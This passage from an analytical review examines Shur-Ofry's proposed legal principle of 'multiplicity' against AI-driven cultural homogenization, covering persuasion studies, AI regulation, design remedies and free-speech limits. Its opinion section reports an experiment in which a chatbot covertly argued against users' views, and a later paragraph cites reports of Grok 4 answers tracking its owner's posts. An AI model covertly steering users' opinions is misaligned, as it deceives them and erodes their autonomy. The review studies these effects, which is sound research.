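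The essays became more varied in how many viewpoints they considered, and the average number rose. Variation in depth of argument depended on the instruction. A general request to improve or rewrite the essay roughly halved it, while a request to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments increased it by 89 per cent. These are differences in scores, though, and two essays with the same depth score can argue for opposite conclusions.

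An experiment with writers comes closer to Shur-Ofry's concern. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks related to their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, both in what they wrote about and in how they wrote it. They also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. This is good evidence that a model can change how people express their own culture while they are using the model. It doesn't establish whether the change lasts once the suggestions stop, or whether it affects what the writers value and remember.

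### Effects on opinion

Language models can change people's minds when someone uses them for that purpose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, apparently mainly because they could produce more information faster. But persuasion need not make people more alike, since models that argue for different sides could make their opinions differ more. Participants also knew that they were in a conversation about the issue, whereas Shur-Ofry is concerned with everyday answers that nobody thinks of as persuasion.

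In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

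This result is a problem for the third premise, which depends on slow influence that users don't notice. If a chatbot deliberately pushing a view barely moved people in eight weeks, an ordinary chatbot that repeats mainstream answers might move them less. The result also fits poorly with a strong version of the second premise, in which users absorb whatever the chatbot tells them.

It does not test homogenization, however. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so supporters and opponents of the policy heard opposite arguments, whereas Shur-Ofry worries about everyone hearing the same thing. It measured how far attitudes moved, not whether participants' views became more alike. People may also hold opinions about economic policy more firmly than ideas about which television series to try. Someone who has never heard of a Danish drama has no prior view of it to defend,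 and won't learn about it from a chatbot that never mentions it. A study of that effect would need to follow what people know of and choose, probably for much longer than eight weeks.

Widespread use of language models could increase variety under some conditions. Ghafouri accepts that models make knowledge within each field more uniform, but argues that they also put it into a standard form that outsiders can understand and combine with ideas from elsewhere. A biologist who reads a conventional summary of an idea from economics might use it in a way no economist would. Variety could then rise across all fields even as it falls within each one.

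Ghafouri thinks the outcome depends on whether people accept what a model gives them or question it and combine it with other material. The student essays offer slight support, since a more specific instruction produced more varied arguments, but the researchers wrote that instruction, not the students. Ghafouri's account of effort suggests that many users will take the first answer, so Ghafouri thinks that questioning and recombining answers depends on expertise and institutional support.

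## What making multiplicity a legal principle would add

Shur-Ofry wants law and policy to provide some of that support, but the harm she describes is hard for lawyers to deal with because it has no obvious victim. In the Hebrew article, she distinguishes individual risks, such as a discriminatory refusal of credit, from systemic risks, where damage to society builds up but nobody can point to a loss of their own. One of her examples of the second kind is false information, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, which gives no particular person a reason to sue. A narrow range of accurate answers is even harder to challenge in court, since no single answer is wrong.

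### The gap in existing AI principles

In the 2023 draft, Shur-Ofry compared this harm with the principles in an American blueprint for an AI bill of rights, a British white paper, the European Union's proposed AI Act and a Canadian bill. Those principles mainly covered safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. She thinks a duty to explain would help somewhat, because users who knew how developers choose training texts might treat a chatbot less like an oracle. But it would not make the chatbot's answers more varied, since explaining how the texts were chosen does not make the choice neutral.

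Rules against bias also fail to cover the problem. The Canadian bill, for example, defined biased output as output that treats an individual adversely on a prohibited ground of discrimination. A list of nineteenth-century figures with no Asian leader does not treat the person who asked for it that way.

She concluded that none of these schemes explicitly included multiplicity or diversity among its principles. The preamble to the final AI Act mentions cultural diversity in Recital 27, which refers to seven ethical principles that experts drew up for the European Commission in 2019. In Shur-Ofry's Hebrew version, the recital calls for developing and using AI in ways that include diverse participants and promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity. The Act also encourages companies to write such principles into voluntary codes. Recitals can guide how courts read the binding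 articles but do not create duties themselves. She found no mention of diversity in the mandatory standards for high-risk systems.

Her 2023 statement is therefore still true of the Act's binding duties, but not of the Act as a whole. The recital falls short of multiplicity, and she calls it a first, partial step. A company could plausibly claim to follow it by hiring a more varied team and making its chatbot available to more people, even if the chatbot still gave each user a single answer.

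### The case of Israel

The Israeli government published an AI policy in December 2023. It contains six non-binding ethical principles based on those of the OECD and leaves binding rules to regulators in fields such as medicine and finance. Its drafters remark that recommending a film or song carries a different level of risk from diagnosing a patient or deciding on a loan. Shur-Ofry infers that general-purpose chatbots will probably not be subject to binding duties, and that the drafters saw no need to regulate AI's influence on culture. The drafters did discuss more varied training data, but only as a way to reduce discrimination.

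Shur-Ofry argues that Israel has more to lose than larger countries. Its cultural life takes place mainly in Hebrew, and also in Arabic, Russian, Amharic and Yiddish, so it supplies only a small part of any model's training text, and its minority cultures supply even less. When she and her colleagues asked people on X about important figures of the nineteenth century, the replies included Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, who was missing from the models' default answers.

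Israeli law already treats preserving culture as a national goal, with statutes on the heritage of Yiddish and Ladino, among others. A multiplicity principle could build on this, since a state that pays to preserve Ladino culture has a reason to care whether chatbots ever mention it. The same reasoning would apply in many countries with small languages.

### Multiplicity by design

Shur-Ofry's first instrument is modeled on privacy by design, the idea that engineers should build privacy into a product and its default settings. European data protection law has made that a legal duty. Multiplicity by design would build variety into chatbots. Its simplest forms are tentative wording, links to sources and a button that generates another answer. Some models also let users raise the temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied, although Shur-Ofry notes that developers warn this can make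 them less accurate.

More ambitious steps include training on texts from more cultures, teaching development teams about models' tendency to favor the mainstream, and eventually replacing next-word prediction. If post-training causes much of the narrowing, changing how developers score answers would address it more directly than replacing next-word prediction.

The main difficulty in applying the principle is deciding which questions have several reasonable answers. If a chatbot treats too many questions as open, it will present settled matters as disputed, but if it treats too few that way, the principle will have little effect. Constant notices that other answers exist could also become so familiar that people stop reading them.

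The essay on collective memory suggests a partial solution. Shur-Ofry describes historical facts as a base layer, where accuracy is crucial, and the meanings communities give to those facts as a further layer, where many voices belong. On this view, a chatbot should give one answer about whether the Holocaust happened, but could describe several ways communities remember it. Other questions involve both layers. For example, whether the bombing of Hiroshima was necessary to end the war depends partly on evidence about Japan's leaders and partly on what one means by "necessary".

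In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a related problem, in which a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the debate through which people would normally decide. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book.

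Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, whereas "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact boundary. Designers could use this distinction to have a chatbot answer an ambiguous question by listing the meanings or asking which one the user intends, and a vague question by pointing out the borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. They object only when the choice leads to a harm on their list, such as the loss of alternatives or of the skill of working through a hard question.

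Their account also covers decisions, which Shur-Ofry's mostly does not. The school district has to keep or remove each book, so it would still have to decide if a chatbot offered it four definitions of a "sex act." When a chatbot decides, residents also lose identifiable decision-makers who must give reasons and whom others can challenge. Multiplicity would restore the missing alternatives, but it doesn't determine who should choose among them.

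### Second AI opinions and public models

Shur-Ofry calls putting the same question to a different model a "second AI opinion". She hopes that one chatbot might suggest the vegetable patty that another left out, and that seeing them differ would remind users that neither is an oracle. This works only if the models give different answers. In *Growing a Tail*, pooling the default answers of six models added little variety. Different models also often make the same mistakes.

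According to Shur-Ofry, pooling added nineteenth-century figures including Florence Nightingale, Friedrich Nietzsche, Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. Einstein was born in 1879 and published his most famous work in the twentieth century, so not every addition was a good answer to the question.

A choice of models also requires competition, but the cost of data and computing power favours a few large companies. Shur-Ofry cites proposals for stricter competition enforcement and for laws that would make dominant companies share their data. Data sharing would help new companies enter the market, but it could work against her aim because they would train their models on the same material as everyone else. In experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records.

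Governments could also fund models, as many fund public broadcasting. Shur-Ofry cites research that links strong public broadcasters to greater cultural diversity. In the essay on collective memory, she reports that Japan, Germany, France and South Korea have built or supported public models. She describes collective memory as a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Private companies therefore have little incentive to maintain it.

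A state could influence what its citizens remember by choosing the texts used to train a public model. Shur-Ofry accepts this risk and thinks public models may be desirable alongside a variety of private ones. Private owners can influence answers too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that tracked Musk's posts.

In one study, models named the same small set of prominent people across languages. A public model would therefore need local material as well as the local language. But museums and archives cannot always digitize works that are still under copyright, and developers can't train models on material that exists only on paper. Shur-Ofry suggests copyright exceptions that would let these institutions digitize entire collections.

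### Personalization

Shur-Ofry rejects personalization, but Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about it in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, using a mathematical model of writing style. They represent a style as a set of proportions, which could include the share of short sentences. In one version, each writer's style gradually moves towards (1 − λ)r + λq, where r is the style the writer prefers, q is the chatbot's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1.

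Suppose one writer prefers 20 per cent of sentences to be short, another prefers 80 per cent, and λ is 0.8. If both use a chatbot whose share of short sentences is fixed at 50 per cent, the first writer ends up with 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44 per cent, and the second with 56. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 12.

Now suppose each writer has a personal chatbot that keeps learning from that writer's text alone. The writer and the chatbot move towards each other, and under these equations both settle at the writer's own preference, so the gap stays at 60 points. If each chatbot instead learns half from its own user and half from the average of the two writers, they settle at 40 and 60 per cent.

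In this example, full personalization preserves all the diversity between users, but each chatbot writes exactly like its user, so neither writer encounters any style except their own. Shur-Ofry objects to this lack of exposure diversity. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of diversity. Thejaswi and colleagues analyze only style, so their result does not show that personalization would preserve a variety of opinions.

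### Fiduciary duties, free speech and AI literacy

In the 2023 draft, Shur-Ofry also proposes a legal duty towards users. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, argues that digital companies should be information fiduciaries, with duties of trust like those of a doctor or lawyer, because users depend on these companies and can't see what they do with personal data. Shur-Ofry sees the same combination of trust and hidden power in chatbots. As part of this duty, she would require providers to show users other views or tell them that such views exist.

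Shur-Ofry concedes that a user who received a useful and reliable answer would struggle to prove a breach. Doctors in many countries must tell patients about reasonable alternatives to a treatment, which is close to what she wants from chatbots, but a patient who sues can usually point to an injury, while a user who never heard of a Danish drama cannot. Loyalty to the individual may also conflict with her aim, because a person who asks for one quick recommendation may be best served by getting just that, even if society would benefit from a longer list.

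The Hebrew article lists three instruments: design, a variety of models, and AI literacy. Fiduciary duties are not among them, but the essay on collective memory returns to an earlier proposal by Shur-Ofry and Guy Pessach for "memory fiduciaries". These would be organizations that use AI to present the past, with a duty to be accurate and consistent with historical facts. That duty is easier to test than multiplicity, but it protects the facts rather than the range of interpretations.

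Making companies add content to their answers also raises a free speech objection. American law restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. Shur-Ofry argues that multiplicity is compatible with free speech because it is neutral about content, banning no answer and making more ideas visible. She adds, following Balkin, that freedom of expression includes a right to take part in making culture, which can justify some duties for companies that control access to information.

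Neutrality may not be enough in the United States, since the Florida law did not favour any candidate either. A standard notice that other answers exist would be easier to defend than a duty to show them. To enforce a duty to show other answers, an official would have to judge the content of a reply to decide whether it included enough different views.

AI literacy avoids this problem. Shur-Ofry wants users to understand that human choices shape a model's answers, that these answers tend towards what is popular, and that it is worth looking further. She sees literacy as a complement to regulation because she thinks no single legal measure can secure diversity. Literacy could not easily replace regulation, because satisfied users have little reason to look for more, as she argues in her case against relying on explanations.

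### What the legal framing contributes and lacks

Treating the harm as systemic gives regulators a reason to act without waiting for a victim. Environmental law already lets an agency limit a factory's emissions without showing whom each tonne harmed. Thejaswi and colleagues describe a similar problem in economic terms, using a mathematical model in which writers conform because it makes their work clearer and better received, but ignore the value their distinctiveness has for others. Writers may therefore conform more than is best for the group, even though each is choosing sensibly.

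Shur-Ofry's use of media law also answers the objection that chatbots just give people what they want. Shur-Ofry cites research suggesting that exposure shapes taste, with formulaic programmes increasing demand for more of them and a varied supply increasing demand for niche works. If so, people's satisfaction with popular answers does not show what they would choose after seeing a wider range.

In her proposals, she also identifies who could do what. The last column below shows what enforcement might involve, using checks that she did not propose.

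| Who could act | Measure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Say when a question is open, or show several answers | Put a fixed set of questions to each chatbot many times |
| Competition authorities | Keep the market open to more models | Test whether competing models give different answers |
| Governments | Fund public models | Have independent reviewers examine the training texts |
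| Legislators | Let archives digitize works under copyright | Track which collections become available |
| Not specified | Teach AI literacy | Test whether people look for alternatives |

None of this settles how much variety is enough, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose one chatbot gives each user a single series, chosen at random from eight, and another gives every user all eight. Over many replies, the pooled answers of both have an entropy of 3 bits, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. A regulator interested in exposure diversity would have to count the options within each reply, while one interested in diversity between users would have to compare replies. The second chatbot would score worst on diversity between users, because every user gets the same eight series.

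Shur-Ofry also doesn't say who would enforce the principle. In the Hebrew article she leaves open whether it should be binding or only ethical, because the answer depends on how AI policy and the market develop. If it is only ethical, she wants governments to offer incentives, such as legal or commercial advantages for companies that meet voluntary standards. Such policies can be short-lived. President Trump revoked one of the documents she surveyed, a 2023 American presidential order on AI, in January 2025, while her article was in the final stages of publication.
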